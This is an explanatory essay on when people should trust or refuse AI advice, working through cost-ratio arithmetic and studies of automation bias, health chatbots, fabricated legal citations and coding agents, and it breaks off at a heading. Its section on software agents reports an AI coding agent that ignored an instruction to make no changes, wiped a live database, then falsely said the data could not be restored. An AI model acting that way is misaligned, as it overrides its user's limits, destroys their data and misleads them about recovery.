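*Knowing When to Pass* describes an experiment in which participants decided, with real money at stake, whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games. They had advice from a more reliable AI, a less reliable one, or none. The advice improved their decisions, but they gave it too little weight. Participants were more likely to follow advice against betting when the AI was more reliable, but no more likely to follow advice to bet. A cautious person might well behave like this, since a bad bet can lose money while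 a missed one only forgoes a win. But the payoffs did not differ between the groups, so other explanations are possible, including a reluctance to gamble on a machine's advice.

### The missing test

A full test would change the cost ratio, preferably in both directions, and measure belief separately from use. Each of the studies above does only part of this.

| Experiment | Changed the cost ratio? | Separate measure of belief? |
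|---|---|---|
| Counting task with two age groups | Yes | None reported |
| Filiz and colleagues | No, raised both costs | No, success rates given |
| Freel and colleagues | No payoffs | Trust ratings, but no choices |
| Bartlett and McCarley | Yes, in both directions | None reported |
| Chancey and Handley | No, raised both costs | Yes |
| Anthis and colleagues | Only through the random price | General expectations of AI |

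No experiment covered here both reverses the cost ratio and measures how reliable people believe the aid is. In *Type of automation failure*, Johnson confirmed that people often think an aid is less reliable than it is. This doesn't show whether costs are responsible, since people might underrate an aid just as much when its errors are harmless. The review *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* notes that researchers have paid less attention to how people adjust their reliance after seeing an error than to what makes them trust a system initially.

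Present evidence suggests that people's reactions follow the costs of errors only loosely. People rely less on an aid when its errors have worse consequences, and with practice they learn where checking is worth the effort. But they also react to how a message is worded and to whether a mistake caused harm by chance, neither of which changes the consequences of the next error. If error management theory is to justify sharp distrust, people should also tolerate more failures when wrongly refusing the aid is worse than wrongly relying on it. The one experiment that tested both scoring schemes, one penalising wrong reliance more heavily and the other wrong refusal, found no such shift.

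A small change to the bidding task would supply such a test. The experimenters could announce the price before participants see the tool's record, instead of drawing it at random. At a price of 5 cents, using the tool when it fails loses 5 cents and refusing it when it would have worked loses 45, so people should use it unless they think it will fail more than 90% of the time. At a price of 45 cents, the two losses are reversed and the threshold drops to 10%. If people are managing costs, one failure after nine successes should lead only those who face the higher price to stop using the tool. If they are simply put off by machines that err, some people offered the tool for 5 cents will refuse it too.

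## If distrust is adaptive, why do people so often trust machines too much?

In recent experiments with AI, people's mistakes have often come mostly from accepting a machine's wrong recommendation and disregarding information that contradicts it. This tendency, known as automation bias, is the most serious empirical objection to the idea that evolution made people wary of machines in general. If it had, most of their mistakes would come from refusing correct advice.

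### Following advice that is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems adapted from a test that tempts people towards a quick wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the experimenters had secretly set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others. People working alone got about 46% right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when its answers were correct and about 31% when its answers were wrong.

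Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They showed misplaced distrust in about 7% of the cases where it was right and misplaced trust in about 80% of the cases where it was wrong, so their behaviour was strongly biased towards trust. These figures cover only problems on which people chose to ask the chatbot, so they may leave out some of the most distrustful behaviour. But in another of the experiments, faulty advice made people less accurate even though Shaw and Nave paid them for each right answer and gave them feedback on every problem.

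Experts can also trust machines too much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

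The experimenters arranged these failures, so the results don't prove that participants judged the evidence poorly. A person may have learned from ordinary use that chatbots usually solve such problems, and a habit of following them could serve her well overall while failing badly on rigged problems. The results do show, however, that no protective distrust stopped participants from following bad advice.

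### Trust that starts high

A defender of sharp distrust can answer that the one-failure rule starts with trust, so what matters is how people act after they have seen a failure.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this by having students discuss five questions with a language model, on subjects such as physics and probability. In one of their four experiments, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against an answer the student had got right and felt very sure of. Some students found out the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

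| Model's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference in the right-hand column is small enough to be due to chance. People lost trust in a bad adviser when they could see its mistakes, but without feedback its record had no detectable effect on their trust. Jones and colleagues also conclude that trust tends to start high and fall, although they had expected people to be wary until an adviser proved reliable.

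This fits the defender's answer fairly well, but the fall was not very sharp. In an earlier experiment with feedback, students changed 56% of the answers that an always-wrong model argued against in the first conversation, and still changed 35% in the fourth. Someone following the one-failure rule would have stopped listening after the first conversation. However, the students may sometimes have found an argument convincing regardless of what they thought of the adviser.

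The last experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. After four correct answers, the AI persuaded 90% of people in the final conversation, but after two correct and two wrong it persuaded only 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. A mixed record therefore hurt the AI much more, which resembles the 2015 results. Unequal costs cannot easily explain this, because participants earned a fixed fee whichever mistake they made. They also did not clearly turn against the AI, since even with a mixed record it persuaded at least as large a share of people as the human advisers did.

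The experimenters didn't tell participants whether the adviser was human, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. People may therefore have reacted to how the advisers argued as well as to whether they were human or AI.

### When accepting the worse adviser is sensible

Another reply is that trusting a machine too much can make sense for the user. Checking its answer takes effort, and someone else may suffer if the answer is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people may accept an output when they lack the time or attention to check it.

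Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn the argument about effort into a formula, building on a framework by Bansal and colleagues. A person sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or works out her own. The model uses five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is correct.
- P_H is the probability that her own answer would be correct if she worked it out.
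- γ is her reward if the final decision is correct.
- β is her penalty if it is incorrect.
- λ is the cost to her of the time or mental effort that working it out takes.

Accepting the AI's answer is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β on average. Working it out is worth P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ. She does at least as well by accepting if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Cancelling the −β on each side leaves P_AI × (γ + β) ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − λ, and dividing by γ + β gives

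P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is how much accuracy she can sensibly give up to save effort. It shrinks as the stakes rise, and it is zero only if working out an answer takes her no effort.

Suppose a travel agent answers customers' questions about visas. Her AI assistant is right 85% of the time, and she is right 95% of the time if she looks up the rules herself. She gains 10 points for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 3 whenever she looks up the rules. Accepting the assistant's answer earns her 7 points on average, and looking up the rules earns her 6. A right answer is worth 20 points more than a wrong one, so saving 3 points makes up for a drop in accuracy of up to 3/20, or 15 percentage points. She should therefore accept any assistant that is right at least 80% of the time. It is rational for her to follow this one even though she knows exactly how much less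 accurate it is than she is.

If a customer loses 500 points for each wrong answer, the agent's extra mistakes lose customers an average of 50 points per question, while she gains 1. If she had to bear that loss herself, her penalty for a wrong answer would be 510 points. She could then give up only about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, so she would look up the rules.

Irlenbusch's survey of economic experiments finds both under-use and over-reliance, and some of the work he covers suggests that blame influences which one occurs. Feier and colleagues found that people who had delegated a task to a machine were treated more leniently after a bad result, while delegating to another person brought no comparable leniency. This reduces the consequences of misplaced trust in a machine for the user. By contrast, Allen and Choudhury found that experienced workers were more averse to algorithms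 because they felt more accountable for accepting bad advice. We would expect both results if people's trust in machines depends on the consequences they face for misplacing it.

The evidence on the effort of checking is more mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output gets harder to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which making checks more worthwhile reduced over-reliance. But in the counting task with two age groups, people reportedly relied on the aid more when checking became easier.

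Holstein and colleagues tested their own proposal with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with the help of an AI's suggestions. Under ordinary payment, people accepted 50.5% of the suggestions without trying to classify the image themselves. When half of the reward depended on solving the image independently, the share fell to 13.0%. People responded to the payoffs, but they also became less willing to use the AI on images where it was better than they were, and some chose to solve an image themselves, then copied the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The experiment changed the reward for independent work but not the effort it required, so it can't show how much of the original reliance was due to effort.

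Some over-trust can't be a way of saving effort. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some people could consult an AI that was almost always wrong on these questions, some saw its answers automatically, and the rest had no AI. Everyone could say "I don't know", which took no more effort than asking the AI. When no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it.

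In some conditions, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing. The two mistakes were equally harmful, so the reliance threshold was 50%. In the first experiment with these payments, people with access to the AI were right on 17% of questions and said "I don't know" to 2%. They lost about 6.4 cents per question on average, compared with about 1.3 cents for people without it.

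Their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100. If they thought they had roughly that chance of being right, answering made sense, but they were badly wrong about their chances. The money made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions, down from 5.4 when nothing was at stake. Wanting to save effort may explain why people don't check an answer, but not why they feel so sure of it.

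### Can any result count against the theory?

A theory that explains distrust by the cost of errors and over-trust by the effort of checking could end up explaining any behavior. If someone keeps using a system that she thinks is wrong 20% of the time, a defender of the theory can say that her cost ratio must be below 4. If she gives up a system she thinks is wrong 5% of the time, the defender can say that it must be above 19. When her choices are the only evidence for the costs, no choice can contradict the theory. Adding effort makes this worse, because the defender can attribute any remaining over-reliance to a large λ that nobody has measured.

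The model of effort also gives little support to error management theory in particular. In Holstein and colleagues' formula, a wrong answer carries the same penalty whether the AI or the person produced it. Like the reliance threshold, the formula needs no evolved bias. If a defender of the theory explains over-trust with the formula and distrust with the threshold, the claim that people have a general adaptation for distrusting machines no longer explains anything, and she has to give it up. She can still hold that people distrust machines more where misplaced trust has worse consequences for them, as long as she specifies those consequences in advance.

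That narrower claim can be tested. If an experimenter sets the cost ratio at 4 and refusing the system takes no extra effort, people should refuse it once they think it will be wrong more than 20% of the time. It would count against the theory if most of them refused it at 5% or still used it at 40%. It would also count against the theory if people didn't respond when the experimenter reversed the costs, and the baggage-screening experiment indirectly suggested that they don't.

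The clearest counterexample would be people who keep following a machine even though they can see its failures, can check it easily and bear the harm themselves. Shaw and Nave's experiment with payments and feedback comes close, but solving the problems without help still took effort. A stronger test would let participants reveal the correct answer with one click for a small, known fee. If they still followed wrong advice when the expected loss was much larger than the fee, neither the effort of checking nor the harm falling on someone else could explain it.

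### Sharp distrust without unequal costs

Even when people do abandon a machine after it fails, they may be acting on a dislike of machines rather than on the consequences of misplaced trust. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates this dislike from a belief that machines are less able. She asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct. She told some participants that the answers came from economists, told others that they came from AI chatbots, and gave the rest no source. All participants saw the same answers and earned 50p for each correct judgement.

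Antoniou found no evidence that people favoured the answers labelled as human. This counts against a strong, standing dislike of machines, although her test for the objective questions could rule out only a gap of 1.5 or more on a scale from −5 to 5. The result doesn't count against error management, because participants forfeited the same 50p whether they wrongly accepted an answer or wrongly rejected one. They also got no feedback until the end, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to a machine's mistake.

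Someone who expects a machine to be almost flawless could lose trust sharply after one failure just by updating on the evidence. Suppose she is 90% sure that a system is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a poor one, wrong in 20% of cases. Overall, she expects it to be wrong about 2% of the time. A failure is 200 times as likely from a poor system as from a good one, so after a single failure her estimate rises to about 19%. If she is already certain that a colleague is wrong about 10% of the time, one mistake doesn't change her estimate of the colleague's error rate. This would explain why people judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's, even if both errors are equally costly.

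Experimenters could test this by telling some users beforehand that the system is wrong about once in ten cases. If high expectations cause the sharp reaction, the warning should greatly reduce the loss of trust after the first failure, whatever the relative harm of trusting too much and trusting too little. Error management theory predicts that people with the same expectations will still stop using the system sooner when misplaced trust does more harm. The 2015 results don't fit very well with the idea that people expect near-perfection, since those who had not seen the admissions model perform expected its predictions to be close less than half the time.

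Antoniou also describes a related explanation by Dietvorst and Bharti. People care less about each extra unit of error as errors get larger, so they may prefer a less accurate human who has some chance of being almost exactly right. If so, this preference should weaken when the algorithm offers the same chance of a near-perfect answer, even if the consequences of misplaced trust stay the same.

**Betrayal aversion.** People may also hate being let down by something they trusted, beyond the loss itself. In *Till Tech Do Us Part* (2025), Kormylo and colleagues define betrayal aversion as a strong dislike for the violation of trust norms. They ask whether replacing human experts with algorithms could reduce it and make people more willing to seek expert advice. If algorithms do reduce it, betrayal aversion would make people harsher towards human advisers than towards machines, which is the opposite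 of algorithm aversion.

Betrayal aversion could still matter with AI that converses like a person. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people whose AI adviser had been wrong in the first four conversations thought it was about as likely to have been instructed to mislead them as to be mistaken. Suspected deception is also a good reason to expect more bad advice, so a test of betrayal aversion has to hold future risk constant. Researchers could tell participants that a system will give bad advice in exactly 10% of cases. For one group, a random fault would cause the bad advice, and for the other, the system would break an explicit promise to check its answers. Betrayal aversion predicts that the second group will be less willing to use the system, while error management predicts no difference because the chance and cost of an error are the same.

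Some people may refuse a machine because they want to make the decision themselves. Irlenbusch reports work by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants made too little use of both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. In another study he covers, telling people how well an AI performed increased their reliance on it but rarely removed their wish to keep control.

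The desire for control explains a general reluctance to delegate better than it explains a reaction to failure, since people give up the same amount of control before an error as after it. Experimenters can hold the loss of control constant by having participants choose between a machine and another person. If control is all that matters, seeing the machine err should not push participants towards the human, but it did in the 2015 study that offered this choice. Error management theory predicts that the size of such a shift will depend on the cost ratio.

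## In which uses of AI does misplaced trust cost more?

In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) say that spam filtering works well about 90% of the time and that they can handle its failures. They are more worried about clinicians they saw trusting a computer model of patients unconditionally while its developers knew that some of its predictions were wrong. A spam filter can be wrong far more often than a medical model and still be worth using, because its user can check the spam folder, while a surgeon can't undo an operation.

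### What raises the cost ratio

The cost ratio, C_T/C_D, tends to be high when harm is permanent, when errors are hard to notice, when the user has a good fallback, and when she is liable for the result.

Permanent harm and unnoticed errors both raise C_T. They work together, because a user can limit the damage only if she notices a mistake in time and can still undo it. Let *k* be the chance that she can do both, *r* the cost of the repair, and *H* the harm if she can't repair it. Then

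C_T = k × r + (1 − k) × H

Suppose an error costs 100 if it is not undone, repairing it costs 5, and wrongly refusing the system costs 2. If a user can catch and undo nine errors in ten, C_T, the average cost of trusting the system when it is wrong, is 14.5, and she should refuse the system only if it is wrong more than about 12% of the time. If she can undo only half of them, C_T rises to 52.5 and the threshold falls to 3.7%. If she can undo none, the threshold is just under 2%.

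Unnoticed errors also distort a user's estimate of how often the system fails. Marai and colleagues point out that plausible but false information is hard to identify without expertise or fact-checking. If a user spots only one error in four, each failure she sees probably means about four have happened, so a reaction that looks out of proportion to the one she saw may be about right. This is a better argument for sharp distrust than unequal costs alone, because it explains why a single failure should lower her trust so much.

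A good fallback, such as a waiter who knows what is in every dish, raises C_T and lowers C_D.

Liability determines how much of the harm the user bears. According to Marai and colleagues, a German court ruled in 2026 that Google was directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The court rejected the defence that users knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. Such a ruling can lower C_T for a reader who wins compensation, though it doesn't reduce the total harm. A doctor, by contrast, remains legally responsible for her patient and cannot freely pass that responsibility to an AI system. She is less likely to be penalised for ignoring a correct AI suggestion than for following a wrong one, so liability usually raises the ratio for professionals.

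### Checking as a third option

Someone who doubts an answer can often check it before deciding whether to use it. Suppose a check costs *v* and always shows whether the answer is right. She can then use the right answers and turn to her fallback for the wrong ones, so she loses only the cost of checking. Her expected losses are:

- p × C_T if she uses the answer unchecked
- v if she checks it
- (1 − p) × C_D if she refuses it

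Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, trusting a wrong answer loses 100 (C_T), and rejecting a right one loses 2 (C_D). Using the system unchecked loses 5 on average, and refusing to use it loses 1.9. If a check costs 1, checking is the best choice. If a check costs 3, refusing is best, although checking is still better than using the system unchecked.

A single failure is also less reason to distrust a system when its output is easy to check. In the earlier example, at a cost ratio of 15 (C_D = 1, C_T = 15), one failure after 19 successes was enough to turn reliance into refusal. The user's expected loss from unchecked use was 0.71 before the failure, and her expected loss from refusing was 0.91 after it. If the effort of a check is equivalent to a loss of less than 0.71, she should have been checking all along, and the failure gives her no reason to change. If it is equivalent to a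 loss between 0.71 and 0.91, she should start checking after the failure. She should give up the system only if it is equivalent to a loss of more than 0.91.

Real checks miss some errors, so if a check finds only a share *c* of them, the loss from checking becomes v + p × (1 − c) × C_T. In the first example, if v is 1, checking leads to a smaller loss than refusing only if it finds more than 82% of the errors, and a quick glance at a fluent paragraph probably finds fewer.

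People also have to make the effort to check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right about three of them. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages participants visited. Eighty-two participants opened a non-AI source for every question, and 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked. Participants with more trust in chatbots checked less often.

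The number of ordinary web pages people opened did not predict whether they answered correctly, although consulting another AI tool did. This result probably understates how useful web searches usually are, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict. But it shows that an easy check can still be unreliable.

### Health advice in rural India

Nearly a million community health workers, called ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), support mothers and newborns in rural India. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations to 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan. In each conversation a chatbot answered a health question, and half of the answers were wrong. Each woman saw four answers and said whether she would follow each one.

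On questions with a clear official answer, such as when to give a vaccine, the workers followed 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones. On questions where the official answer conflicted with local realities, such as when a family resists a hospital birth, they followed 61.7% of the wrong answers. None of the workers had used a chatbot based on a language model before, and the researchers didn't tell them during the tasks which answers were wrong, so the results measure initial trust rather than the reaction to failure.

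Wadhwa and colleagues argue that relying too much on a chatbot is a more serious mistake than relying on it too little. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot hasn't helped. But if she acts on a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose or push a family in the wrong direction. They conclude that being conservative is usually safe, though they don't estimate the size of either harm.

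C_D is the loss from rejecting a correct answer compared with following it, whereas their argument compares rejecting it with never having had a chatbot. If the chatbot correctly advises sending a woman to hospital with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the worker would otherwise have kept her at home, she could die if the worker rejects the advice. The chatbot wouldn't have caused her death, but following its advice might have prevented it.

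Whether caution is safe therefore depends on how good the existing care is. Suppose the worker's own decision is right with probability *g*, whether or not the chatbot is right. Let *A* be the harm from following a wrong chatbot answer and *F* the harm from her own mistake. Relying on the chatbot loses p × A on average, and refusing it loses (1 − g) × F. She should refuse when

p > (1 − g) × F / A

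| How often she is right unaided | Refuse if the two mistakes are equally harmful | Refuse if the chatbot's mistake is four times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Chatbot wrong more than 10% of the time | More than 2.5% |
| 50% | Chatbot wrong more than 50% of the time | More than 12.5% |

The right-hand column might apply to a drug dose, where acting wrongly can do more harm than doing nothing. The middle column fits a missed referral better, because the patient suffers the same harm whoever overlooked the danger.

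Wadhwa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that *g* is always high, including limited training, minimal supervision and delayed access to expert advice. One worker said her supervisor was often a few kilometres away and that she rarely had a phone signal. Another typed 1,000 vials instead of 100 and asked for help. Her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking about her mistakes.

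On the other hand, the participants had an average of about 15 years' experience, and one said she had seen everything in the tasks first-hand. The study had no group answering without a chatbot, so we can't tell how often the workers would have been right on their own. Their existing knowledge is probably adequate for routine questions and much weaker for unfamiliar ones. If so, refusing the chatbot is safest on routine questions, where the chatbot has the least to offer.

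The harm from misplaced trust also depends on what the chatbot recommends. A patient wrongly told to stay at home may die, whereas an unnecessary hospital visit loses the family time and money, and perhaps some faith in the health service. A worker could reasonably act on most advice to refer a patient without checking it, but check any advice to wait. This protects patients better than distrusting the chatbot in general, which would lead her to reject both kinds of advice.

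To guard against a wrong answer, the worker usually loses less by checking it than by refusing to use the AI, particularly for doses and for advice not to seek care. She can look in her training manual or ask a colleague. If she can't check, refusing makes sense when she already has a sound procedure to follow. The case for refusing is much weaker when she has no such procedure and a delay would be dangerous.

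The style in which a chatbot gives advice can prompt users to check it. Wadhwa and colleagues presented the same advice in four styles. When it came as a story about another ASHA, the workers followed 90% of the wrong answers to clear questions and all of those to contested ones. When it came in the formal voice of the health department, they followed 9.1% and 7.1%, while still accepting about nine in ten of the correct answers. The two low figures are imprecise, since they amount to roughly one answer in 11 and one in 14, but the difference between the two styles is very large.

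One worker explained that she already knew the right answer, and that the official style made her slow down and compare. This check takes little effort, but it relies on what she already knew, so it would help less with a question her training never covered. Wadhwa and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect might fade as the official style became familiar.

### Court filings with invented citations

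In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, now keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

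The problem may be easing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he gives most of the credit to better AI models and tools. But some of the decline could come from delays in finding cases. Robert's figures imply about 944 cases from before 2026, whereas Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. If Charlotin is still adding old cases, the latest quarters are probably incomplete too.

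These counts don't show how likely a particular citation is to be false, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-assisted research and the database can't include fabrications that no court noticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33% in specialist legal research tools. The tools have probably improved since those tests. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

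The penalties vary widely. In the May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, many of the most recent cases ended in a warning, especially for people representing themselves, and most fines on American lawyers were between $1,000 and $2,500. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she had used AI to draft most or all of a brief, not verified it, and then been less than forthcoming about it.

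ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports $109,700 in sanctions and costs in one Oregon matter and a $30,000 fine from the Sixth Circuit. It puts the US total for the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000 or more. The tally is certainly incomplete, since it records only $250 for February, when the Fifth Circuit alone imposed $2,500.

Invented citations can cause losses beyond money, including the loss of rulings that other people thought were final. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Charlotin's database includes a Georgia case in which the state's supreme court vacated a trial court's order, and a Quebec case in which a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities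 that did not exist.

Liability stays with the user. The Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) says that a lawyer's duty of competence includes understanding the technology's risks as well as its benefits. A firm's precautions don't necessarily protect the lawyer who signs the filing. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. The court did not sanction the firm, which had rules on AI use and had trained over 200 people, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself.

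All this might seem to justify refusing AI citations altogether, but the arithmetic favours checking them. Suppose a lawyer values her time at $300 an hour. Looking up a citation takes two minutes, or $10. If she refuses a valid citation, she needs half an hour to find another, or $150. If 2% of her assistant's citations are invented, her expected losses for each one are:

| What she does | If an invented case costs her $2,500 | If it costs her $39,000 |
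|---|---|---|
| Uses it unchecked | $50 | $780 |
| Looks it up | $10 | $10 |
| Refuses it | $147 | $147 |

The larger penalty makes refusal better than unchecked use, but a lookup is much better than either. With a $2,500 penalty, a lookup is the best choice whenever the chance of an invented case is between 0.4% and about 93%. If courts noticed only one invented case in ten, the expected penalty would fall to $250, and a lookup would still be worthwhile when that chance was above 4%. The lawyer hardly needs to know how reliable her assistant is, and one invented case gives her little reason to change her habit of looking up every citation.

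The Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, offers free tools for checking citations. Its search takes a user to the case behind a citation, and Hicks says that developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. But a lookup shows only that a case exists. As Hicks explains, the lawyer has to read the case to find out whether it supports her point, and she needs a citator, a service that tracks later rulings, to find out whether another court has overturned it. She has to know the client and the dispute to notice that a brief concedes something it shouldn't.

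These subtler errors are more expensive to check for. The lawyer in Brinsa's account learned that his quotations were false and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The cases were real, so confirming that they existed would not have revealed the errors. Reading each case might take 20 minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $100. A lawyer who thought only 2% of the descriptions were wrong, and who counted only a possible $2,500 fine, would expect to lose $50 by not reading a case, so she might skip it. Her client, who could lose in court, would want her to read it.

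A lawyer who refuses to use the assistant still has to read any case she finds herself. Checking the assistant's cases is therefore the easier way to protect herself, as long as she reads them. Checking is harder for people without legal training. They can look up a citation for free, but they may not be able to tell whether the case helps them, and many use AI because they can't get a lawyer.

### Software agents that can delete data

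A chatbot's mistake does no harm until someone acts on it. A software agent carries out its own commands, so it may do damage before its user sees the mistake.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. By his public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It nevertheless ran commands that wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and the restoration worked.

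Lemkin misplaced his trust when he relied on the agent to obey an instruction. If he had also believed its message about the backup, he might have lost the records for good, and testing that message took him very little effort. The outcome was much less harmful than it could have been because the deletion turned out to be reversible, which depended on the database and not on the agent's reliability.

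Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Unlike Lemkin's freeze, which was only an instruction, these measures limit what the agent can do.

Giving an AI agent limited permission can cost much less than either refusing to use it or checking it constantly. Imagine a company that gives an agent routine database tasks. Each task carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent will destroy data, which would cost the company 50,000 units. Having an employee do the task by hand costs 20 units, and having the employee approve every command the agent issues costs 2. If the agent instead works on a copy, with the live data backed up, each task costs 0.5 units and a destructive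 mistake costs 100 units to repair.

| Protection | Expected loss per task | If the agent is ten times as likely to destroy data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 500 |
| Refuse the agent | 20 | 20 |
| Approve each command, catching every error | 2 | 2 |
| Approve each command, catching 90% of errors | 7 | 52 |
| Work on a copy | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Without protection, the cost ratio is 2,500, and the company should refuse an agent that destroys data more than about once in 2,500 tasks. With the copy, the ratio falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 16.7%, because the agent's mistakes do much less damage even though it is no more reliable.

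The right-hand column also shows why approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. An employee who approves hundreds of harmless commands may stop reading them carefully. If she misses one dangerous command in ten and the agent is worse than the company thought, the company loses more by relying on her approval than it would by refusing the agent. The copy protects the company even if no one is checking the commands carefully or the company has misjudged the error rate.

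If an agent with full access to live data destroys some of it, the company should withdraw that access at once. It also has to keep a backup that the agent can't delete. It can keep using the agent on a copy of the data, where the same mistake would cost 100 units to repair.

Some actions, such as emailing customers, paying a supplier or publishing private records, can't be done on a copy, and nobody can reliably reverse them. The company can let the agent prepare these actions and require a person to carry them out. If they are rare, the person has a better chance of reading each one properly. If they are too frequent for anyone to read, and a single mistake would be ruinous, refusing to let the agent perform them is the remaining protection that gives up the least.

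## Where does refusing a good system cost more?

A company that stops an AI agent from touching its live data can usually give the work to an employee who will do it more slowly but safely. Refusing a machine is much more dangerous when whoever takes over makes more mistakes than the machine did.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It uses expected values in much the same way as signal detection theory. The inputs are:

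- π, the chance of a failure before anyone has looked
- m_A and m_H, the shares of real failures that the automation and the human miss
- f_A and f_H, the shares of normal cases in which each raises a false alarm
- C_M and C_F, the losses from a miss and from a false alarm, compared with getting the same case right

The expected loss with automation is π × m_A × C_M + (1 − π) × f_A × C_F. Putting m_H and f_H in place of m_A and f_A gives the expected loss with a human. The automation is therefore the better choice when

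π × C_M × (m_H − m_A) > (1 − π) × C_F × (f_A − f_H)

The left-hand side is the loss the automation prevents by missing fewer failures, and the right-hand side is the loss its extra false alarms cause. Its error rates matter only in comparison with the human's.

Suppose a factory has a gas leak on one shift in 100. Missing a leak costs 1,000 units and a false alarm costs 1.

| Who watches for leaks | Leaks missed | False alarms | Expected loss per 1,000 shifts |
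|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 10% | 5% | 1,050 |
| Skilled inspector | 5% | 5% | 550 |
| Night guard | 25% | 1% | 2,510 |

When the detector misses a leak, the manager may want to switch it off. If the inspector is available, she should have been using him instead all along. If the guard is her only alternative, she should keep the detector unless she comes to think it misses more than about 24.6% of leaks.

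Relying on a machine can be right even where misplaced trust is the more expensive mistake, if the human is fallible enough. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives an industrial example. When an alert signals that a milk container is empty, a control-room operator can start the cleaning process or inspect the container first. A needless inspection costs 750 Israeli shekels on average, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. At those costs, he should inspect if the chance that the alert is wrong exceeds 13%. But when he also thinks the container is empty, that chance is only 0.003%. Even when he suspects a false alert, he should start cleaning, because the alert is much more accurate than he is.

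### Breast screening

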